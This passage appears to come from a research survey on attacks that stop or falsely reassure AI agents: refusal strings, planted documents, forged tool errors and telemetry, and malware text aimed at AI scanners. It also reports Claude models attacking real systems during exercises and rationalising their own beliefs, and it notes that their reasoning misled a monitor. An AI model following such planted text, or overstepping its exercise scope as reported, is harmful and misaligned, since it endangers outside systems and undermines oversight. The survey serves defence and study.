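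One text can block several questions, because the forbidden request has the same effect whatever the user asked. An attacker who knew how the retrieval software worked needed to plant 785 texts among 5.2 million documents to stop GPT-3.5 from answering about 3,900 of 4,232 HotpotQA questions, or roughly five questions per text. The number of questions each text can block depends on how similar the questions are. On the other two datasets, the system retrieved each text for little more than one question.

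Some of the defences that had helped against gibberish failed here. Rewording the questions made no real difference, and retrieving more documents raised the attack's success rate. A filter for exact duplicates caught almost none of the planted texts, because each was slightly different. Measuring perplexity did expose the attack, because the text reads unnaturally where the retrievable part meets the forbidden request. Suo and colleagues expect that an attacker could make this transition read more naturally.

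Neither team tested a model released after 2024. A test from June 2026 suggests that the underlying weakness remains in some current systems. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) examined a sample of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through JavaScript packages. Many development teams have a language model check such packages before they install them. The sample file began with text that resembled classified material about weapon systems, followed by the malicious code.

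Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several AI systems in the ways people normally use them. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read it to the end and reported both the planted text and the malware. Gemini did so in its chatbot but returned a blocked response through its programming interface. Claude refused in every setting. Cohen tested only one file, on that month's configurations, and gives no success rates. Still, the test shows that the outcome depended less on the model's ability than on whether a guardrail, a separate safety layer that checks inputs and outputs, was in place.

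In the blocked cases, the model often had the right answer. Cohen saw it begin responses that identified the suspicious code and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced them with a refusal. A better model would not have helped, because the guardrail intervenes without waiting for the model to reach a conclusion.

A refusal by a scanner is also more dangerous than a refusal by a chatbot. If the surrounding software treats "no answer" as "nothing found", it will install the package, and everyone who relies on the scanner will be falsely reassured. Cohen recommends recording a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to another kind of check. He also suggests treating the planted text as a warning. Legitimate JavaScript packages almost never open with weapons documents, so finding one at the start of a package has a very high likelihood ratio in favour of malware.

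### Fabricated failures

An agent may also stop because it thinks it can no longer do the work. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes Mac malware that steals browser data and stored passwords and lets its operator run commands on the victim's computer. SentinelLABS assesses with high confidence that the malware belongs to a group of malware aligned with North Korea.

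The program also contains 38 fabricated system messages, apparently written for AI systems that examine suspicious files. Some report expired access tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failed operations. Others warn of security flaws in the analysis itself. The text imitates the formatting that analysis software uses to separate its own messages from the file, so the model may mistake them for reports from its own tools. An agent that accepted them would believe that its session had broken, and might abandon the analysis or cut it short, despite having learned nothing new about the file.

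This kind of forgery exploits the fact that an agent reads genuine system messages and the malware's contents in the same context. A human analyst who sees a warning about a full disk can open another window and check the disk. Unless the agent has a tool for doing this and uses it, a forged warning looks as credible as a real one.

A careful reader would still have reason to doubt the 38 messages, because they all come from a single file that somebody already suspects. They therefore count as one source, however many separate faults they describe. Malware in a working session could produce the same messages as a broken session, so the messages alone do little to distinguish the two. The number of messages is also suspicious, since a session that had really run out of memory early on would probably not have gone on to read the rest.

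It is unknown whether the messages have ever stopped an AI analyst. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and reports no test of the messages on any model. The closest measurement is the benchmark described earlier, in which planted claims about the current state of a task sometimes succeeded even against a filter, but those claims had other purposes and were tested on different models. A simpler injection in the Skynet malware of 2025 failed when Check Point Research tried it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

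### Strings reserved for testing

An agent can be stopped without being made to believe anything. Anthropic runs separate programs called classifiers alongside its Claude models, and these can cut off a response partway through. Developers have to make sure their software handles such interruptions. Anthropic published a fixed string of characters that always triggered a refusal so that developers could test this without writing a harmful request.

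The string worked just as well when an outsider put it where a Claude-based agent would read it. It gave the model no evidence that the task was dangerous or impossible, so the likelihood ratios in the earlier sections do not apply to this attack. Even an agent that weighed evidence perfectly would have stopped as quickly as a gullible one.

The refusals could also continue after the agent left the page, because a string that entered the context from a web page went back to the classifier with every later call. Anthropic told developers in its documentation to remove or change the refused turn before continuing, or the refusals would go on. Frichette warned in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that if an application stored and replayed its conversations, a single poisoned entry could block every later request until somebody cleared it. He listed support tickets, wiki pages and error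 logs as possible entry points for the string. A customer could also put the string in their own conversation to switch off an automated compliance check.

In March 2026, an agent built on Claude was editing Wikipedia under the name TomWikiAssist, on a schedule set by its operator. According to *TomWikiAssist*, a report on The Wikipedian, a site that covers the encyclopedia, volunteers recognised the agent's new articles as AI-written, which Wikipedia's rules forbid. An editor then put the refusal string on the account's talk page, and the agent stopped responding.

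The agent's own account, clawtom's *The Refusal String Attack*, describes how this looked to the operator. Every scheduled session that fetched the talk page ended without an error message, much as it would have after a timeout or a bug. The logs showed usage policy violations, so the cause seemed to be something the agent was doing. The operator removed its Wikipedia task, but the sessions kept failing because the string was already in the stored context. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the context and changed the software to replace the string before the model read it. When another Wikipedia editor tried the string several days later, it had no effect.

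The editors had good reason to stop this agent, so the episode isn't a clear case of a forced stop on a legitimate task. But the method would have worked equally well against a permitted task. Anyone with a Wikipedia account could edit the page, and the attacker had to guess that the agent ran on Claude but needed to know nothing else about it.

By May 2026 Anthropic had changed its service so that the string no longer triggered refusals. By then malware authors had adopted it too. The threat-monitoring company Dataminr reports that the group behind Shai-Hulud used refusal strings to block AI-powered code analysis, and that alleged source code for a new version of the malware appeared online on 12 May. The sample that Cohen tested in June relied on text about weapons instead. Anthropic could retire a test string without affecting real requests, but making its classifiers ignore weapons material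 would weaken them.

A model provider can make the stop easier to notice. Anthropic announced in June that flagged requests to Claude Fable 5 would visibly pass to another model, Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal (quoted in Willison, 2026). A stated reason would have considerably shortened those twelve hours of debugging.

### Tools that prolong a task

A malicious tool can also keep an agent busy instead of stopping it. The extra work looks like progress to the agent, which eventually gives the right answer but takes far longer and costs far more than it should.

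*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) built tools of this kind using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Each call to the tool requires the agent to write out a long piece of text. Every call but the last returns a notice that the job is under way and needs another call, and the last returns the result. Llama 3.3 70B wrote an average of 81,830 tokens (words or parts of words) per question instead of 260, and still succeeded on 96% of the questions, against 98% with the honest tool. In a simulator, six open-weight models wrote 66 to 658 times as much text, and other jobs on the same computer ran at about half their usual speed.

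Monitoring programs that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks. They caught a cruder attack, which gives the agent an irrelevant puzzle, much more often because the puzzle stands out from the task, while repeated calls to a slow tool do not. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) obtained a smaller effect in *OTora* by leading agents to web pages containing demanding problems. Agents running on models such as GPT-OSS-120B did up to ten times as much reasoning, with almost no loss of accuracy. *From Shield to Target* (2026) applies a similar attack to the safety checkers that monitor agents.

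The attacker here wants the agent to keep spending, which is nearly the opposite of a jammer's aim. Li and colleagues count an early failure as a success for the defence, because an agent that gives up stops spending. But a user who can wait and pay loses less from a slow correct answer than from a refusal.

Prolonging a task can also stop it if the agent has a deadline, a step limit or a budget, because the agent may reach the limit before it finishes. The navigation traps of Zhan and colleagues, which lead an agent round in circles, can have the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues capped the number of tokens or tool calls, most agents still finished, because the malicious tool prolonged the work only as far as the cap allowed. An attacker who wanted to force a stop could withhold the result until the limit had passed.

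Even an ordinary-looking tool reply can be expensive if it is long, because the agent's software usually sends it again with every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate the effect. Suppose the context starts with *P* tokens and every tool reply adds *T* more. Over *N* calls, the model reads

$$N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

tokens in total. With *P* = 1,000 and *T* = 400, ten calls come to 28,000 tokens and twenty calls to 96,000. Doubling the number of calls more than triples the bill, and the second term dominates as the task gets longer.

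Most of the paper's 243 main runs used older models. The most expensive attack session that the researchers could price cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive normal session. As a small check, they also ran eight sessions of one document-search task on GPT-5.5. A single reply padded with 400 extra tokens added about 400 tokens to each of the next three calls, even though the later replies were normal. When every reply was padded, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. All eight sessions still found the right document, so the check confirms that the extra token use recurs in a recent model, but not that it can stop one.

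Deleting old tool replies, the obvious remedy, can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. On tasks that depended on earlier replies, agents that lost them completed only 2 of 12, while agents that kept short automatic summaries completed 10 or 11. On comparable tasks, keeping summaries also cost less than keeping everything.

The paper also proposes limits on the size of the context, its growth between calls, the number of repeated calls and the total spend. Together, these limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks when the researchers replayed them. The test favours the limits, because a recording can't adapt to them as a live attacker could. Tool developers have mostly not adopted such safeguards. In a random sample of 95 public code repositories for MCP servers and their connections, the researchers could verify a safeguard in 17, and only one limited cost. The shortage of cost limits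 may matter less than it seems, because a spending limit fits more naturally in the software that runs the agent, which the survey did not cover.

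## Documents and tool outputs that create false confidence

A forced stop leaves the task undone, so somebody may eventually ask why, but a falsely reassured agent finishes its task, and its final report can look entirely normal. In the software update example, a forged "safe" report could change the agent's answer when someone asks whether the update is safe, raise its stated confidence, or make it install the update.

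These effects don't always occur together. The models that Kanaan and colleagues tested often rated a notice as barely credible and then acted on it, so their stated belief was right but their action was wrong. Most experiments measure only one of the three effects, and a result for one doesn't necessarily apply to the others.

### One wrong tool reply

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measured how often agents recover from one altered tool reply. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered a HotpotQA question correctly, replaced one tool reply that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with unaltered tool replies. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration. The agent still gave the right answer in 87.5% of the runs they judged. GPT-4.1 recovered 94–98% of the time and Llama 3.3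 70B 71–78%.

Most of these recoveries were silent. In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when a reply was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually not when it was fluent and false. A silent recovery may only mean that the agent found the right fact in a later reply, or remembered it from training, since HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia. Either way, the agent and its user keep trusting the corrupted tool. The 87.5% figure also depends on the later replies being accurate. If an attacker controls the only source for a fact, the agent has nothing to recover with.

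In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured separately whether agents noticed a fault and whether they recovered from it. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares, and in most trials one tool call went wrong. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format, such as a number shifted by 20–60%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no fault, partly because the tasks produce genuine errors of their own. Compared with that baseline, explicit errors raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and wrong values raised it by 32.

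An attacker can force an agent to stop by forging an error, since a forged error is easy to notice. To falsely reassure the agent, the attacker can forge a value in the expected format, such as a price or a sensor reading.

Kraishan instructed two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result, but they noticed no more faults than before. Models with a reasoning mode noticed problems 9.3 points less often than their counterparts without one, yet changed their plans 10.4 points more often, and the two groups recovered about equally well. An agent can evidently change its actions without registering that anything is wrong. A single wrong value had no clear effect on how the tasks ended, much as in the HotpotQA runs. But these alterations weren't aimed at any particular outcome, whereas an attacker would alter the value that decides one.

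An incorrect tool reply can also make an agent abandon a correct answer. *ToolGate* (2026) had an agent that interprets images answer immediately before and after a tool call. In 309 cases, the agent was right before the call and the tool made an ordinary error, not one designed to persuade. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these cases (13.9%).

### How much weight models give to evidence

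An agent that keeps its answer may still have given some observations the wrong weight. Poker allows a direct test, because software can calculate how far each bet should change a player's beliefs. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 statements of belief from Llama 3.1 70B in a two-player game. They compared these with two calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions.

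The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first calculation, so it had learned little from the opponent's actions. It gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. When new evidence arrived, it changed its beliefs by three to six times too much, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (the correlation was about 0.06). An agent that treated update reports this way would react about as strongly to an anonymous forum post as to a scan, which would help attackers because weak evidence is the easiest to forge.

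The result covers a single model from 2024. The newer reasoning models in Filbry and colleagues' study did far better when their prompt included the likelihoods, but a poker player or an agent reading the web has to infer them.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that asking a model how confident it is, which might seem like a safeguard, can make it easier to talk out of a correct answer. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful language, then sent up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. In one version, the models also had to rate their confidence from 0 to 5. This made them give up correct answers more readily in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's resistance dropped by 18.7 percentage points on average. When a model did give in, its stated confidence had usually started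 at about 4.2 and fallen from message to message, so the ratings gave some warning.

The rating's effect varied too much to support a general rule. Against the basic persuasive messages, Qwen 2.5 7B's resistance score on hateful language fell from 61% without the rating to 5% with it, while Mistral 7B's score on general knowledge rose from 9% to 45%. These are older models, and the messages came from a conversation partner, whom a model may treat as more authoritative than a web page.

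Kanaan and colleagues found that asking the model to rate how credible a notice was gave mild protection against harmful actions. Huang and colleagues instead asked the model how sure it was of its own answer. Asking about credibility may direct the model's attention to the source, but this explanation is a guess because neither study tried both questions.

A plain instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments did better, raising GPT-4o-mini's resistance from 60% to 95% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 13% to 39%. But all the messages argued for falsehoods, so the test didn't measure whether the instructed models would also reject a true correction.

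Changing an agent's belief may do little to change its behaviour. In *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tried to persuade agents of a view on a controversial topic, then gave them an unrelated coding or web research task. The persuasion had weak and inconsistent effects on how the agents worked. When the researchers instead wrote the belief into the message that set the task, agents ran 26.9% fewer searches and visited 16.9% fewer sources than agents given a neutral message.

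An agent that searches less is less likely to find evidence against a forged claim. An outsider can't normally add text to the message that sets the task, but a forged note in the agent's memory might have nearly the same effect if the software reloads it at the start of a new task.

### Planted documents and fabricated evidence

Zou, Geng and colleagues showed in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) how planted documents can change a RAG system's answer. They added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and then-current models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The systems retrieved five texts for each question, so a model could see only the false ones, which agreed with each other, and have little reason to doubt them. Zhan and colleagues induced false beliefs by altering tool replies. An attacker may also be able to mislead an agent without planting anything false,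 by influencing which true documents it sees.

*PoisonedRAG* measured whether the answer changed, while Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how strongly models said they believed a false claim, from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). They had GPT-4.1 distort real news articles into false claims, write evidence for them and revise that evidence to be more credible. The 4,800 cases covered eight subjects, such as health and sport, at three levels of difficulty. The table gives average belief in the hardest claims, which stay close to the original article but change its conclusion.

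| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With revised evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, no reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

First-draft evidence barely changed the scores and lowered some of them, so the quality of the evidence does affect the models. Revised evidence raised every model's score above the midpoint of 3, and a single revised piece raised GPT-5's scores by 85%. The method also worked on false claims that had circulated in the real world, raising GPT-5's average from 1.65 to 3.14.

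Across all models and difficulty levels, belief rose by an average of 93%. That figure overstates the attack's success on the easiest claims. GPT-5's average belief in those claims rose by 140%, from 1.19 to 2.86, but this was a move from firm disbelief to uncertainty, so an agent that acts only at high confidence would still not act. On the hardest claims, GPT-5 ended up leaning towards belief.

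Qwen-turbo's belief in the false claims was 23% stronger when it reasoned first. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they are given and weigh consistency more heavily than truth. Kraishan's finding that reasoning models detected fewer faults is consistent with this. Reasoning helped the models that Filbry and colleagues tested, but those models were given true premises.

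The paper also argues that larger models can be more susceptible, because Qwen2.5-72B ended with higher belief scores than Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives little support for this. The larger model's score was already higher before it received any evidence, and it then rose by 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 for the smaller model.

Some of this was reasonable, since human experts judged 89.5% of the evidence credible and the models had only the claim and the evidence to go on. A careful reader who usually finds such reports reliable would also have been swayed. To do better, the models would have needed a second source or some way to check the evidence they were given.

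Wan and colleagues also gave the models 800 requests for advice, including whether to get vaccinated. Fabricated evidence changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's. GPT-5 often switched from cautious suggestions to riskier ones. However, the models only gave advice, and no agent in the study had to carry out an action.

The proposed remedy is a second model that reads the evidence first and adds a warning about the evidence's apparent intent. For GPT-5 on the hardest claims, the warning lowered average belief from 3.91 to 2.81 when GPT-4.1 wrote it, to 3.37 when GPT-5 did, and to 3.51 when Qwen2.5-72B did. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabricated evidence, which may be why it recognised the intent so well. A defender can't count on having the attacker's model. Even 2.81 was well above the 1.94 that GPT-5 gave with no evidence.

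A bigger doubt is whether the warnings also reduce trust in honest evidence. In a preliminary check, GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated pieces as supporting the claims they came with, but genuine evidence also supports its claim, so this check doesn't distinguish the two. The belief scores don't settle the question either, because they cover only false claims. If the warnings lower belief in true claims by as much, they simply make the model discount all evidence, like a higher *e* in the forgery formula.

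### Forged verdicts and comments in code

Some attackers directly tell an AI analyst what verdict to give, as in the Skynet malware, which contains an instruction to report that no malware was found. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that someone uploaded the program from the Netherlands in June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files. The program looked unfinished because it printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere, and the researchers could only speculate about why its author had included the instruction.

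The injection in the Skynet malware had no effect in tests on o3 and GPT-4.1. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the model behind the company's analysis system correctly labelled the file malicious and flagged the injection attempt. The company believes Skynet is the first documented malware that tries to evade AI detection in this way. The failure of one clumsy attempt on two models is weak evidence that better attempts would fail, and Check Point Research expects attackers to improve.

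A code comment can offer false evidence that the code is safe, rather than instructing the reviewer to say so. Programmers often use comments to explain why an apparent fault is harmless, so reviewers have good reason to read them, and attackers can exploit this by writing false ones. Experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results on how well this works against language models that look for security flaws.

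In Thornton's tests of eight models, reported in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), comments arguing that the code was safe had no significant overall effect on detection, though they caused 28 individual misses. In one of three runs, RepoAudit, an AI code-auditing tool, dropped a genuine finding because of a planted safety comment.

In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested four detectors on 125 flawed pieces of code. An attacking program wrote false comments and revised them in response to the detector's explanations. The code itself stayed the same, but the comments changed the verdict to "safe" for 91–100% of the flaws that each detector had previously caught.

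Part of the gap probably comes from repeated attempts. An attack counted as successful if any of ten kinds of comment worked within five rounds of revision. First attempts, which already drew on the detector's explanation, succeeded only 15–37% of the time, depending on the kind of comment. A simple comment written without feedback did far worse than the full attack. The detectors also ran on small or older models, the strongest being GPT-4o. So a ready-made comment may rarely fool a current model, but an attacker who can query the detector freely and read its explanations has a much better chance.

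In the detector that failed every time, several agents debate each finding, and one of them is assigned to defend the code. In some of the successful attacks, that agent took its argument from the false comment, and the review board accepted it.

A detector only outputs a verdict, but when a company uses it as a gate for new code, other software can act on that verdict, and a "safe" result may let a flaw through without any further decision.

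Telling the detector to distrust comments gave little protection and sometimes made matters worse. Separately analysing the code with the comments removed helped more, where the detector's design allowed it. Filtering out comments that the visible code can't confirm was the most reliable defence. Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against deleting every comment because earlier work had shown that honest comments help models find flaws. According to *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, the Codex Security tool similarly treats text in the code as data and dismisses a finding only on evidence from the source.

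### A false statement from the operator

An agent can also hold on to a false belief when nobody is attacking it. In 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions described a fictional scenario without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, and published a longer assessment of four in September. In July the company thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on.

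In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to find information hidden on a target machine. Once online, it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept calling its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the system as real at only about 1% of its steps.

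By Bayes' rule, Mythos 5 should soon have doubted the original statement. Suppose the instructions leave a chance of one in a thousand that the internet is real. Ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and bring the chance to about one half. Mythos 5 saw far more than ten signs, though many were related. But it explained them as features of a very elaborate simulation. A perfect copy of the internet would produce the same signs as the real one, so each sign has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two hypotheses, and no number of signs can favor either. Mythos 5 should instead have rejected its explanation for having a low prior probability, since somebody would have had to build working copies of email providers, payment services and PyPI for a single exercise.

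The model's actions also did not change with its stated belief. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, and edited the preceding tool output. When signs of a real internet were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to about 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

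Even a small chance of attacking a real company should have mattered, because abandoning an exercise does far less harm. The model at one point put this chance at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% when the researchers asked why it was continuing. It retreated from its earlier admission of risk in 56% of similar exchanges and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. Under the two-threshold rule, belief determines action, but here the model seems to have adjusted its stated belief to fit the action it had chosen.

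In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it, because the name matched and the site was reachable. More proof that the company was real only reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the site from 69% to 67%. A notice from the site that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero.

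Mythos 5's reasoning misled a second model, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems. The monitor flagged about 1% of the run's actions when it could read the reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50% when it could not.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Models that called these tests simulated were right, so the figures measure recklessness more than misjudged evidence.

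The judgements of the separate copies are consistent with one authoritative statement outweighing many observations in the incidents, but they do not prove it. Those copies lacked the task and hours of the model's own work as well as the statement, and Anthropic does not report rerunning the exercise with only the statement removed. Its other tests point to momentum, the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

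The pressure to finish the task mattered too. An internal research model, which had also concluded that it was inside a copy of the internet, quit every time the researchers offered it an approved way to do so soon after it lost its target. Training may also have contributed, since many of the environments these models learn in are simulated.

The incidents are still weaker evidence about attacks because the false statement came from the operator, whose instructions an attacker in this threat model can't write. A web page making the same claim would carry less authority. When Anthropic added signs of a simulation to tool outputs, Mythos 5 almost never said that the target might be real, but its actions did not change significantly.

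Mythos 5 was more likely to stop when the researchers added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet. It dropped the planned upload in every replay, although in 22% of them it searched for a simulated place to upload instead. The added statement was true, but an attacker who can write tool outputs could add a false one and perhaps stop a legitimate task.

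## Spoofed sensor and telemetry signals

Spoofed signals can stop or falsely reassure an agent that doesn't use a language model or read any text. A cognitive radio uses frequencies licensed to someone else, such as a television station, when the licence holder isn't using them. It listens before it transmits and has to stay silent if it detects the licence holder's signal. An attacker who imitates that signal can keep the radio silent on a free channel for as long as the imitation lasts.

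Several radios often pool their findings, because a hill or a building can hide the station from any one of them. An attacker who controls one radio can then send the group false reports. Suppose there are three radios and the other two report correctly. If the group transmits whenever one radio reports the channel free, a false "free" report while the station is on the air makes the group interfere with it. If the group stays silent whenever one radio reports the channel busy, the attacker can't cause interference but can silence everyone with a false "busy" report. A majority vote protects against both false reports. It doesn't help against an imitation of the station's signal, because all three radios detect the imitation and report the channel busy.

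### Vehicles and aircraft

Many driverless cars carry lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Attackers can create a phantom obstacle by sending their own pulses into the sensor, and a car that acts on the reading brakes or stays stopped. Interference can also hide a real obstacle, so that the car keeps driving when it should stop. The car can check the lidar against cameras and radar, but it still has to decide what to do when they disagree.

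Stopping a driverless car can be much easier than spoofing its sensors. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet, where it kept the car from moving until somebody removed it. Because the cone was a real object, even a perfect test for fake sensor signals would have found nothing wrong.

Aircraft are vulnerable to similar versions of both failures. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks likely. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory released on 21 January by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), describes two flaws in the system. One lets an attacker transmit false locations, which can make aircraft that don't exist appear on the cockpit display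 and may trigger an instruction to climb or descend. This doesn't stop the flight, but it can lead the crew off a safe course. The other lets an attacker pose as a ground station and set the system's sensitivity to its lowest level, which turns off the climb and descend instructions. According to OPSGROUP, an organisation for international flight operations staff, the sensitivity command exists to reduce nuisance alerts at some airports.

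Turning an alarm off reassures people because they treat its silence as evidence of safety. Suppose a working alarm is silent in 99% of safe situations and 2% of dangerous ones. Its silence has a likelihood ratio of about 50 in favour of safety. Once an attacker has disabled the alarm, it is silent in every situation and the ratio is 1, but pilots who don't know this will trust the silence as much as before.

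CISA rated the flaw that lets an attacker disable the instructions as more severe, at 8.2 out of 10, than the one that allows fake aircraft, at 6.1. Operators can fix the first by upgrading the transponder or moving to the newer ACAS X system, but the second has no fix yet. Both attacks worked in a laboratory under very specific conditions. CISA considered them unlikely outside the laboratory and knew of no one who had used them there.

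### Forged telemetry

In computer systems, something like the role of sensors is played by telemetry, the log entries, measurements and request records that operators use to judge whether a service is healthy. Some companies now let AI agents read this telemetry, diagnose faults and propose or carry out repairs. Outsiders can write part of it, because an application that rejects a request often records the request, including any text the sender put in it.

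Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, spoofed telemetry to attack agents that run IT systems. Their attacker had no privileged access and didn't know which model or agent the target used. The attacker sent requests that were bound to fail, with text that gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful "repair". The flood of failed requests also set off the alert that called in the agent, although nothing was wrong with the system.

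The experiment covered three test applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. The harmful repairs were installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known security holes, and weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 trials they checked by hand.

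The attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% against GPT-4o. The hotel service was the hardest application to attack, with a success rate of 82%, because outsiders could insert text only into recorded web addresses, where encoding garbled it.

Ordinary prompt injections, delivered the same way in the easiest of these settings, never worked. The agent recognised them as malicious in just over half the attempts and mostly ignored the rest. As with the refund disputes and code comments described earlier, false evidence worked when commands did not. Two commercial-grade injection detectors missed all the false diagnoses, and a third detector caught 15% of them.

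The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and blamed the errors on it, although the attacker's text didn't mention the version. An engineer asked to approve the repair would have found a correct detail in the report and might have trusted the rest.

The closest test on models newer than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), which planted harmful commands in cloud logs, often disguised as documented fixes, and gave agents the tools to run them. The software intercepted the commands before they could do damage. The table shows how often each model ran the planted command word for word, how often it ran any dangerous command, and how often it did so when nothing was planted in the logs.

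| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran any dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

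Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs (last column) as it did under attack, so its 16% is weak evidence that the attack had an effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran dangerous commands of its own in 19% of the attacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, which suggests that the planted text still influenced it. The harmless-log figures come from only 50 runs per model, and simple pattern matching determined which commands counted as dangerous.

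Telling the agents to investigate without applying fixes cut the rate at which they ran the planted command to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran it 30% of the time. This precaution is simple, but it sacrifices the automatic repairs that such agents are meant to make. The logs' format hid the planted text from security filters. Google's filter caught none of the 32 attacks and Microsoft's caught one, although both detected the same text outside a log.

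Forged telemetry can also persuade an agent that an attack isn't happening. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), GPT-4o mini reviewed log entries from attacks on a network. When an entry included a false note from an administrator approving it, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Marking the logged text as untrusted data cut this to 15%. Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the log contained a forged ending and a forged verdict, 96% of summaries left out the attack or played it down. These summaries almost never contained an explicit "harmless" label, so a monitor checking for that label would have missed nearly all of them. The study used one small, older model and artificial logs.

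Pasquini and colleagues propose replacing anything an outsider wrote with a placeholder, such as a numbered user name, before the agent reads it. When they repeated the experiment with this defence, it blocked every attack. It had almost no effect on the agent's performance on genuine faults, where the agent completed 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it. However, the defence uses the same tool that carried out the attacks to find the places where outsiders can write, so the test couldn't reveal places that the tool misses.

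The defence suits repairs because an engineer can usually fix a fault without knowing what an outside user typed. A security analyst sometimes needs that text, since the malicious request is often the main evidence of the attack.

### Checking sensors against a physical model

Physics limits what a genuine sensor reading can show, whereas a log entry can contain almost anything. For example, a tank of water can't cool by 30 degrees in a second. A controller that knows the equations governing a system can check its sensors against those equations and against one another.

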